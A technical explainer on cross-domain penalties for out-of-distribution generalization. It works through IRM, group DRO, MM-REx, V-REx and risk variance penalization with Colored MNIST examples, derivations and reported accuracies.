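# Cross-domain penalties for out-of-distribution generalization: V-REx, Deep CORAL, Fish and Fishr

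## Training on several domains and what a penalty adds

Domain generalization means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Each source is called a domain (or, in many papers, an "environment"), such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists examples of systems that fail outside their training conditions, including self-driving systems in unfamiliar light or weather and medical systems trained on one hospital's data and used at other health centres.

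A cross-domain penalty is a term added to the ordinary training loss that grows when a chosen statistic differs between the training domains. V-REx compares the average loss in each domain, Deep CORAL compares statistics of the network's internal features, and Fish and Fishr compare gradients, the derivatives of the loss that determine each update of the weights. All four methods are based on the hope that a model that behaves similarly across the training domains will also do so in a new one.

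### Risk and the ordinary objective

Each domain $e$ has its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The training data contain a labelled sample from each of several domains, and the learner is tested on another domain from which it has seen neither inputs nor labels. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without any data from the test domain, every method has to assume that some statistical regularity holds across the training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

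The risk of a domain is the model's average loss on it. For a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it as

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train, minimizes the average of these risks over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of training domains, with each risk estimated on the available examples:

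$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(\theta).$$

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) use this form in *Fishr*. Krueger and colleagues instead weight each domain by its number of examples. When the domains are equally large, the two forms are equivalent, and the objective does not depend on which example came from which domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They argue that shuffling the sources together makes training and test data look alike but discards the information about which patterns were stable across sources.

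### Colored MNIST

The same paper introduced Colored MNIST, a small artificial task that later work on penalties has reused. It takes greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and builds each example in three steps.

1. The digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and the digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. With probability 0.25 the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
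3. The image turns red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that with probability $p_e$ it takes the opposite colour.

Only $p_e$ differs between domains. It is 0.1 in training domain A, 0.2 in training domain B, and 0.9 in the held-out domain, where the link between colour and label is therefore reversed. Each training domain holds 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels, according to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022).

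A model can rely on the shape of the digit or on its colour. The error rates of the two pure rules follow directly from the construction:

| Rule | Domain A | Domain B | Training average | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Predict from shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimizing the average training error selects colour, whose error is 0.15, over shape, whose error is 0.25. The selected rule is then wrong on nine held-out images in ten. Letting the model combine both cues does not fix this, because when shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, the label matches colour about 65% of the time. The most accurate combined rule therefore still follows colour in every case and uses shape only to adjust its confidence.

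Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this task and repeated each run ten times. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the held-out one. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone. ERM's training accuracy exceeds the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network also memorized some images.

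### Adding a term to the average

The training data do hold evidence against colour. Its error is 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, while the error of shape is 0.25 in both. ERM averages that difference away, and a cross-domain penalty brings it back into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, D(\theta).$$

Here $D(\theta)$ measures how much the chosen statistic differs between the training domains, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly that difference counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is plain ERM. At a large $\lambda$ a model with a higher average risk can win if it is more even across domains, and in Colored MNIST that is the desired outcome. (Group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the risk of the worst training domain in place of the average, needs no such term.)

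Ramé and colleagues sort the methods into three families, according to whether they seek agreement in the features, in the predictors or in the gradients. For two domains A and B the comparisons look like this:

| Family | Method | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Deep CORAL | Covariance matrices of the features |
| Predictors | IRM | Whether one classifier head is optimal in both domains |
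| Predictors | V-REx | The two risks, through $(R_A - R_B)^2$ |
| Gradients | IGA | The two average gradients, through their squared distance |
| Gradients | Fish | The two average gradients, through their inner product, which training increases |
| Gradients | Fishr | The variances of the per-example gradients |

Computing feature statistics does not require labels, but computing risks and gradients does. Ramé and colleagues consider the use of labels an advantage of the gradient methods, because a penalty that ignores labels cannot detect a change in the relationship between features and labels.

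The choice of statistic also affects what happens as $\lambda$ grows. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analysed simple models in which each feature has its own adjustable strength. In these models, a penalty on gradient means (IGA), or on feature means and covariances together, can remove an unreliable feature completely once $\lambda$ passes a finite threshold. Matching feature covariances alone, or gradient variances as in Fishr, shrinks such a feature steadily but never eliminates it.

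### Four kinds of shift

Whether training on several domains or adding a penalty helps depends on how the held-out domain differs from the training domains. Krueger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change in $P_e(X,Y)$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but a given input keeps its label. For example, one clinic may treat mostly students and another mostly pensioners, but the same scan calls for the same diagnosis in both. Under concept shift, the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. For example, the same headline about tonight's football final would refer to soccer in Manchester and American football in Dallas.

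*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a second pair of terms, for shifts between training and test in the features that don't determine the label. Diversity shift comes from such features that appear only in training or only in test, as when a model learns from photographs and is tested on sketches. Correlation shift comes from those that appear in both but are related to the label differently. In the standard example, which Arjovsky and colleagues also use, most training pictures of cows show them on green pasture, and the model then fails on cows standing on a beach.

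With $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions, $S$ for the non-causal features found in only one of them and $T$ for those found in both, Ye and colleagues measure the two shifts as

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If the two labels are equally common, the colour feature in Colored MNIST has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.75. The correlation shift is this large because the share of red images with label 1 drops from 85% in the pooled training data to 10% at test.

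The two pairs of terms overlap but don't match exactly. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, while correlation shift can occur with or without a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. When cows appear against different backgrounds, $P(Y\mid X)$ for the whole image stays the same and only the mix of pictures changes. In Colored MNIST, $P(Y\mid X)$ does change. A red digit with the shape of a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.94 in the pooled training data and 0.25 in the held-out domain. A perfect learner with unlimited data would not need the background to recognize a cow, but it would still use colour in Colored MNIST. As Krueger and colleagues point out, where $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same everywhere, every predictor already counts as invariant, and methods that aim only at invariant prediction offer no expected gain over ERM.

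### Invariant representation and invariant predictor

Papers in this literature use "invariant" in two ways. Suppose a network consists of a featurizer $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier head $w$, the last linear layer, which turns features into class scores. The network has an invariant representation if the distribution of the features, $P_e(\Phi(X))$, is the same in every domain $e$. It is an invariant predictor if the distribution of the label given those features, $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$, is the same in every domain.

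In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every domain, including the held-out one, so a network that uses only colour has an invariant representation. But the relationship between colour and label changes across domains, with red images having label 1 in 90% of cases in A, 80% in B and 10% at test.

The reverse also occurs. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One training domain has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. The distribution of $X_1$ differs between the domains, but the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself in both. The scatter around that prediction changes, but their definition of invariance requires only the expected target to match. A regression on both variables fits the training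 data better and puts most of its weight on $X_2$, with a coefficient of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Since $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, this regression fails in any domain where something else sets $X_2$.

An invariant representation and low training error do not guarantee low error in the target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a single input variable. In the source domain, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. In the target domain, they are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct in both domains. A featurizer that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two distributions identical, both uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 is now in the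 upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. At each point, any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error by the same amount.

Matching features across domains also causes errors when the domains have different label shares. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in how common label 1 is, with half of the cases in one and nine tenths in the other. Matched features force the classifier to predict label 1 equally often in both. If it is perfect on the first domain, it predicts label 1 half the time, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the cases in the second. A classifier trained on the first domain without matching would have transferred. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) generalizes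 this result to a lower bound on target error when features match perfectly and source error is zero. The bound rises with the distance between the label shares.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to find the invariant predictor directly. It looks for a featurizer $\Phi$ and a single head $w$ on top of it that is optimal in every training domain, and among such pairs it chooses the one with the lowest total risk. In Colored MNIST this rules out colour. The best head on colour alone gives the predicted class log-odds of 2.20 in domain A, where colour is right 90% of the time, and 1.39 in domain B, so no single head is optimal in both. The best head on shape gives 1.10 in either domain.

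As stated, the problem has an optimization nested inside another, since checking a featurizer means solving for the best head in each domain. IRMv1, the practical version, fixes the head as the number $w = 1$ and treats the network's output as the whole predictor:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient is zero when neither scaling the outputs up a little nor scaling them down would lower the risk in that domain. A network that uses only colour fits the pooled 85% best by outputting log-odds of 1.73. These log-odds are too small for A and too large for B, so the derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087. Their squares sum to only 0.015, while this network's cross-entropy loss, summed over both domains, is 0.28 lower than that of the best shape rule. The weight $\lambda$ must therefore exceed roughly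 19 before the objective favours shape over this particular colour rule. Experiments use far larger values. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) kept the weight at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then raised it to a value drawn at random between 100 and a million.

In the original experiments, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy on the training domains and 66.9% on the held-out one, where ERM reached 17.1%. The 2021 re-examination found that IRMv1 could fail on a variant of this task in which colour was the invariant feature. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's originators, calls the empirical evidence for its superiority over ERM limited, citing among other work the DomainBed benchmark that he built with Gulrajani. He blames the hard optimization problem and the labels, which supply only a few bits of supervision per example, too few to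 identify an invariant mechanism.

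## Equalising the risk across domains: V-REx

V-REx grew out of a worst-case method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Group DRO trains a model for the least favourable mixture of the training domains. A mixture takes a share $q_e$ of its examples from each domain $e$, and because a risk is an average over examples, the risk on a mixture is the same weighted average of the domains' risks:

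$$\min_\theta \;\max_{q_e \ge 0,\;\sum_e q_e = 1}\; \sum_e q_e R_e(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\; \max_e R_e(\theta).$$

The maximum in group DRO puts all the weight on the domain with the highest risk. This barely helps in Colored MNIST, because colour has an error rate of 0.20 in its worse training domain and shape has 0.25, so group DRO still favours using colour. No mixture of A and B has more than 20% of its images in the colour that contradicts the label, while the held-out domain has 90%. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, group DRO reached 22.3% accuracy on the held-out domain, only slightly more than ERM.

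### Negative weights

Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which Krueger and colleagues propose as an extension of group DRO, lets the weights fall below zero. They still sum to 1, but each may go as low as a chosen bound $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta) = \max_{\sum_e q_e = 1,\; q_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta).$$

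The maximum assigns $\lambda_{\min}$ to every domain except the worst one, which takes the rest. At $\lambda_{\min} = 1/m$ all weights are equal and the objective is ERM's. At $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ it is group DRO. Below zero, it helps to rewrite the objective in terms of gaps:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta) = \max_e R_e(\theta) + |\lambda_{\min}| \sum_{e=1}^m \Big(\max_{d} R_{d}(\theta) - R_e(\theta)\Big).$$

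The objective now penalises a model for every domain on which its risk is below its worst risk. If the largest gap in risk between two domains is $\epsilon$, the objective is at least the worst risk plus $|\lambda_{\min}|\,\epsilon$. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, this bound grows without limit for any model with a gap, so only models with equal risks can minimise the objective in the limit.

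Colored MNIST makes the extrapolated domains concrete. Domains A and B differ only in the share of images with the contradicting colour, 0.1 and 0.2, so a combination with weights $q_A$ and $q_B$ is a domain where that share is $0.1q_A + 0.2q_B$. The worst such domain for the colour rule is:

| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Weights on A and B | Error of colour there | Error of shape there |
|---|---|---|---|
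| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | −3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −7 | −7 and 8 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Below −0.5 the shape rule beats the colour rule. At −3 the set of extrapolated domains includes one in which colour predicts the label no better than chance, so the predictor with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy ignores colour. At −7 the set includes the held-out domain.

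That last row works because the held-out domain of Colored MNIST lies exactly on the line through A and B. Krueger and colleagues assume more generally that test domains vary in the same directions as the training domains, but further. A change that never occurs between the training domains, such as a new scanner when all the training hospitals own the same model, lies outside every combination of those domains. Extrapolation can also go too far, since a weight below −8 puts the share of contradicting colours above 100%. Krueger and colleagues accept such "quasiprobability" distributions as a mathematical device, and note that negative weights can make the objective non-convex even when every individual risk is convex.

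### The variance penalty

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) replaces the maximum with a smoother term, the variance of the training risks:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big).$$

This form sums the risks. Dividing it by $m$ gives the average risk plus a penalty with weight $\lambda = \beta/m$, so values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable. At $\beta = 0$ the method is ERM. As $\beta \to \infty$, the objective grows without bound for any model with unequal risks, as in MM-REx.

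The variance equals half the average squared difference over all pairs of domains, so for two domains it is $(R_A - R_B)^2/4$. With two domains, MM-REx penalizes the absolute difference instead. With more domains, the two methods can also differ in which domains they treat as hard. For risks of 0.10, 0.39 and 0.40, MM-REx gives the same negative weight to the domains at 0.10 and 0.39, although 0.39 is almost as high as the worst risk. V-REx compares each risk with the mean of 0.30 and treats both 0.39 and 0.40 as hard. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, which they use mainly for geometric intuition.

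On Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the risk, the comparison between the two pure rules is short:

| Rule | Sum of risks | Variance of risks | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.0025 | $0.30 + 0.0025\,\beta$ |
| Shape | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Shape wins once $0.0025\,\beta$ exceeds 0.20, which means $\beta > 80$.

Networks train on cross-entropy, however, and can lower the penalty by being less confident. If a colour-only network gives its predicted class log-odds of $a$, its loss in B exceeds its loss in A by exactly $0.1a$. At moderate $\beta$ the best colour-only network therefore keeps following colour, but with a smaller $a$. With this hedging, shape overtakes colour at a $\beta$ of about 90.

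Even then, the network still relies slightly on colour. When this reliance is very small, the reduction in average loss is proportional to it and the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough reliance always lowers the total objective. For a network that already uses shape with its best log-odds of 1.10, the remaining contribution of colour is roughly $190/\beta$ for large $\beta$, or about 0.02 at $\beta = 10{,}000$.

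Wang and colleagues derive a general version of this in their simple models. When a model that has learned nothing has the same risk in every domain, as in Colored MNIST, the V-REx penalty has no second-order term in the strength of a feature and first acts at fourth order. The second-order term determines whether a feature starts to grow, so V-REx limits an unreliable feature but does not prevent it from appearing. When the starting risks differ between domains, a second-order term appears, and it can be positive or negative. If the domains with the higher starting risk are those where the unreliable feature predicts best, using the feature brings the risks closer together, so the penalty encourages its use.

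### What the gradient does to an easy domain

The effect of the variance on training is easiest to see in its gradient. Write $\bar R$ for the mean of the $m$ risks. Differentiating the variance with respect to one risk gives $\frac{2}{m}(R_e - \bar R)$, since the deviations from the mean sum to zero and the change in the mean drops out. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^m \Big[\,1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e - \bar R\big)\Big]\, \nabla_\theta R_e.$$

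V-REx is thus ERM with a weight on each domain that changes during training. The weights always sum to $m$. For two domains with risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the weights are:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the easy domain (risk 0.2) | Weight on the hard domain (risk 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | −1 | 3 |

At $\beta = 10$ the model stops learning from the easy domain. At $\beta = 20$ the update includes gradient ascent on that domain, so its risk may rise unless the step that improves the hard domain also lowers it. In general, a domain's weight turns negative when its risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean. For the colour rule in Colored MNIST, domain A's weight is negative at any $\beta$ above 20, and shape becomes the better solution only at a much larger $\beta$.

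Raising a training risk is necessary in this task because the colour rule has low risk in A only because of a correlation that later reverses. In the V-REx paper's sweep on Colored MNIST, $\beta = 100$ gave the lowest worst-case risk on the two training domains, so group DRO would select that model. Larger values of $\beta$ raised the training risks further but gave more consistent performance on domains with other colour-label correlations.

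Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, write the same gradient in its average-risk form and connect the reversal to label noise. Memorizing a mislabelled image lowers the training loss, so ERM always encourages it, whereas IRM and V-REx can discourage it. They added random label errors to the training domains of Colored MNIST and chose models using a small validation set from the test distribution. ERM was competitive when there was little noise, but IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed it as noise increased. With 25% label noise and 20,000 training steps, neither method severely memorized the noisy labels, although a network that memorizes everything has zero loss in every domain and so satisfies both penalties.

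The advantage was much less consistent on photographs. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, and in CelebA, where gender correlates with hair colour. They then measured each model's accuracy on the group of images it classified worst. With two training domains that each mixed all the groups, V-REx reached 66.6% on Waterbirds and 69.9% on CelebA, compared with 64.6% and 65.4% for ERM. When each group was its own domain, V-REx did worse than ERM, with 59.2% against 61.4% on Waterbirds and 60.2% against 63.1% on CelebA.

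### When equal risks identify the causes

Equal risk is a weak condition, since a model that always predicts the same class has an error rate of 0.5 in both training domains of Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues therefore define the REx principle as choosing the lowest-risk model among those whose risks are exactly equal across domains, and they prove two theorems about when this model is the causal one.

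The theorems use structural causal models, in which a fixed rule, the variable's mechanism, computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. An intervention $do(X_j = x)$ overrides the mechanism of $X_j$ and sets it to the constant $x$. The proofs rest on three assumptions:

1. The inputs $X$ include all the direct causes of the label $Y$.
2. Domains differ through interventions on $X$, and the mechanism of $Y$ stays the same.
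3. The irreducible error in predicting $Y$ from its causes is the same for every input. The authors call this homoskedasticity.

The theorem for linear models is that the REx solution for a linear predictor trained with squared error has exactly the causal coefficients if the domains include three distinct interventions on every input variable. The number of domains required grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so ten inputs require thirty interventions.

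The case of a single cause shows why three values are needed. Let $Y = \gamma X + \varepsilon$, where $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and let a predictor use a coefficient that is off by $\alpha$. Without intervention its risk is $\alpha^2 + \sigma^2$. Setting $X$ to 1 or to −1 gives the same risk, so these three domains have equal risks for any $\alpha$. Setting $X$ to 2 gives $4\alpha^2 + \sigma^2$, which equals the other risks only if $\alpha = 0$. In the general proof, the risk under $do(X_j = x)$ is a quadratic function of $x$. It can match the risk without intervention at no more than two values of $x$ unless the error in that coefficient is zero, so equal risks at a third value imply that the error is zero.

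The other theorem does not assume linearity. It requires a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss such as cross-entropy for which only the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected value. With such a loss, a predictor that satisfies REx over every possible intervention on $X$ outputs the true distribution of $Y$ given its causes at every input. The causal mechanism has the same risk in every domain, because it never changes and assumption 3 makes every input equally hard. Any other predictor must differ from the mechanism at some input $x$, and it has strictly higher risk than the mechanism in the domain created by $do(X = x)$, where every example has that input.

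This domain set is infinite, and the authors present the theorem only as insight into how equal risk relates to causal invariance. They add that ERM would not recover the mechanism even with all these domains, since its solution depends on how much data comes from each. If nearly all the data came from the Colored MNIST training domains, ERM would still learn to rely on colour.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, reach equal risks by another route. They treat a model's risk as a random quantity that depends on the domain drawn, estimate its distribution from the training risks, and minimize a high quantile $\alpha$ of it. The estimated distribution is smoothed, with a tail that extends beyond the largest training risk, so it allows for domains harder than any seen in training. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method selects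 predictors with equal risks. A later treatment of the method, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), gives conditions under which the causal predictor of a linear model is the only equal-risk predictor with minimal risk, and presents them as a generalization of earlier results of this kind. The conditions have to ensure informative interventions on the inputs. The standard requirement for solving a linear regression is not enough when some inputs are effects of $Y$, because without interventions one cannot determine the direction of causation from the data.

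### Domains with unequal noise

Real domains are more likely to violate the equal-noise assumption than the other two. V-REx uses only the size of each domain's risk, so it treats a domain the model fits poorly the same as one whose labels are hard for any model to predict. If blurred scans are harder to diagnose and one hospital has more of them, even the best possible diagnostic rule has a higher risk there, and V-REx penalizes the rule for the difference.

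A small change to Colored MNIST makes V-REx fail. If the preliminary label flips with probability 0.25 in domain A, as before, but with probability 0.15 in domain B, the error of shape is 0.25 in A and 0.15 in B, while the error of colour is still 0.10 and 0.20. Both rules have a variance of 0.0025, so they receive the same penalty. Colour has the lower average error, so it has the lower V-REx objective at every $\beta$.

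The damage goes further in the linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the risk

$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma^2 + (b-1)^2\sigma^2 + b^2.$$

The risk is the same at both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. This solution ignores the cause $X_1$ and copies the effect $X_2$, with a risk of 1 in each domain. The causal rule, which predicts $Y$ from $X_1$, has risks of 10 and 20. ERM already relied mostly on $X_2$, and V-REx worsens this error by relying on it entirely. For a general model of this form, Krueger and colleagues show that equal risk forces $b = 0$ and recovers the cause if only the noise in $X_2$ varies between domains, but recovers the effect if only the noise in $Y$ varies.

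Their experiments on these linear tasks agree with the algebra. They measured the mean squared error between the true and estimated coefficients, separately for causes and effects. When the noise in the effects varied between domains, V-REx's error stayed below 0.01 throughout, close to IRM's. When the noise in the target varied, the error on the coefficients of the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM in the plainest version of the task. In a version that mixes the inputs together, so that no single input is purely a cause or an effect, the error on the causal part was 7.8 for V-REx and 0.04 for IRM. Subtracting each domain's variance of $Y$ from that domain's risk, to correct for the noise level, did not solve the problem and made the results worse in the tasks where V-REx had worked.

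IRM copes better because its definition of invariance concerns only the expected label and not the noise around it. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) replaces equal risk between domains with the condition that, within each domain, the model's average squared error should be the same at every value of its own prediction. The level of error may differ from domain to domain. In the linear example, the causal rule satisfies this condition, with a constant error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Copying $X_2$ violates it because the error grows slightly with the size of $X_2$. The method also assumes that every non-causal predictor violates the condition in at least one domain, which becomes less plausible the more alike the domains are. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) does penalize differences in risk between two domains, but it claims that the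 causal coefficients give equal risks only in linear models where domains differ by additive shifts.

### The experiments of Krueger and colleagues

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from the IRM paper and replaced only the penalty. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Training domains | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
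| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

V-REx, MM-REx and IRM all learned to rely mostly on shape, and the differences between them are within the reported spread. Their settings were tuned on the test set, so the results show that suitable settings exist, but not whether anyone could find them without labelled data from the held-out domain.

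Krueger and colleagues expected V-REx to help more when the input distribution also changes. A toy example in their appendix shows why. A model cannot distinguish two kinds of input, A and B, and A makes up a share $q$ of each domain. If mistaking A for B has a loss of 3, the reverse has a loss of 1, and the training domains have $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, then both ERM and group DRO always predict B. Their risks are 0.3 and 0.6 in training, but 2.7 in a domain with $q = 0.9$. Only a model that predicts B a quarter of the time has equal risks across domains, and its risk is 0.75 for any $q$. V-REx with a large penalty finds this rule, which has a higher risk in both training domains.

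"Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" tests the idea on three variants of Colored MNIST that keep the changing link between colour and label and add an imbalance between the training domains. The first varies the share of the digits 0 to 4, which also changes how common each label is. The second varies the share of particular digits within the classes. The third splits red and green into two versions each and varies their mix. With the original hyperparameters, V-REx clearly outperforms IRM on all three.

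To rule out an unlucky choice of hyperparameters, they then drew 340 random combinations at each level of imbalance and counted how often each method beat chance. At strong imbalance, IRM never did, while V-REx did in 4.4% of the draws for class imbalance, 23.7% for digit imbalance and 2.0% for colour imbalance. This supports the claim that V-REx can solve tasks where IRM fails, but for class and colour imbalance only about one setting in 20 to 50 beat chance, and a user would again have to find it without test labels.

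V-REx also outperformed both IRM and ERM on simulated robots. The experiments used modified tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent saw a noisy version of the robot's state together with a clean copy of one or two of its components. The copy was multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain, so it was more informative than the noisy state but had no stable relation to the reward. The penalty weight and its schedule were tuned on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and the methods were then compared on two others, walking and spinning an object with a finger, with ten runs each. Noise levels also vary in this setting, which should favour IRM, so the paper infers that robustness to changing inputs mattered more here. This comparison is cleaner than the one on Colored MNIST because tuning and evaluation used different tasks.

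The gain nearly vanished on photographs and drawings. The settings were tuned on VLCS, a collection of photographs, and used unchanged on PACS, which consists of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. V-REx averaged 71.1% on PACS, compared with 70.9% for IRM and 70.6% for ERM. V-REx also performed about as well as ERM on the DomainBed benchmark.

### Risk variance penalization

The variance in V-REx has no derivation from the worst-case problem that motivated it. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, close that gap with a small change, replacing the variance of the risks with their standard deviation $s$:

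$$R_{\text{RVP}}(\theta) = \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta) + \lambda\, s\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

The standard deviation follows from limiting how far the mixture weights may move from equal shares. If the weights are $q_e = 1/m + d_e$, where the $d_e$ sum to zero and $d$ has length at most $\lambda/\sqrt m$, the weighted risk is the mean risk plus the inner product of $d$ with the deviations of the risks from their mean. This product reaches its maximum, $\lambda s$, when $d$ points in the direction of the deviations. RVP therefore minimizes the worst-case weighted risk over a ball of weight vectors with radius $\lambda/\sqrt m$. When $\lambda$ is large enough, some of these vectors contain negative weights, as in MM-REx.

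With two domains, RVP with weight $\lambda$ is exactly MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min} = (1-\lambda)/2$. With more domains, Xie and colleagues show that the MM-REx objective for each model equals the mean risk plus a multiple of $s$, and they give upper and lower bounds on that multiple. The multiple can differ between models, so their description of the two methods as equivalent holds more loosely in this case.

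The change also alters training, because the weight on a domain's gradient in RVP, $\frac1m\big[1 + \lambda (R_e - \bar R)/s\big]$, depends on how many standard deviations its risk lies from the mean, not on the size of the gap. With two domains, the bracketed factor is $1-\lambda$ for the easy domain and $1+\lambda$ for the hard one, however close the risks are. In V-REx, the weights return to 1 as the gap closes. RVP can therefore reach exactly equal risks at a finite $\lambda$, while V-REx only approaches them, but RVP's gradient jumps where the risks become equal.

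The theory also gives a formula for choosing $\lambda$, assuming that the training domains are random draws from a larger population. If $\lambda = 1.96/\sqrt m$, then for a fixed model and many domains the RVP objective exceeds the average risk over the whole population with a probability of about 97.5%. With three training domains, $\lambda$ is 1.13. The guarantee relies on a normal approximation, which is crude for three domains, and it covers only the average risk across domains. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a mean error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the shape rule has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The formula gives 1.39 for two domains, which still favours colour. The quantile approach of Eastwood and colleagues targets the risk on a single new domain. If risks were normally distributed, it would use $\lambda = 1.96$ at the same 97.5% level,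 without dividing by $\sqrt m$, and colour would still have a slightly lower objective than shape (0.248 versus 0.25).

A small variance does guarantee that the worst risk among the domains already seen is close to their mean risk. *ProME* (2026) proves that the worst of $K$ risks is at most their mean plus $\sqrt{(K-1)\operatorname{Var}}$, and with two domains the bound is exact (for colour, $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$). *ProME* applies this bound to groups that an algorithm infers from the training data, so it adds a term for how poorly the inferred groups match the true ones.

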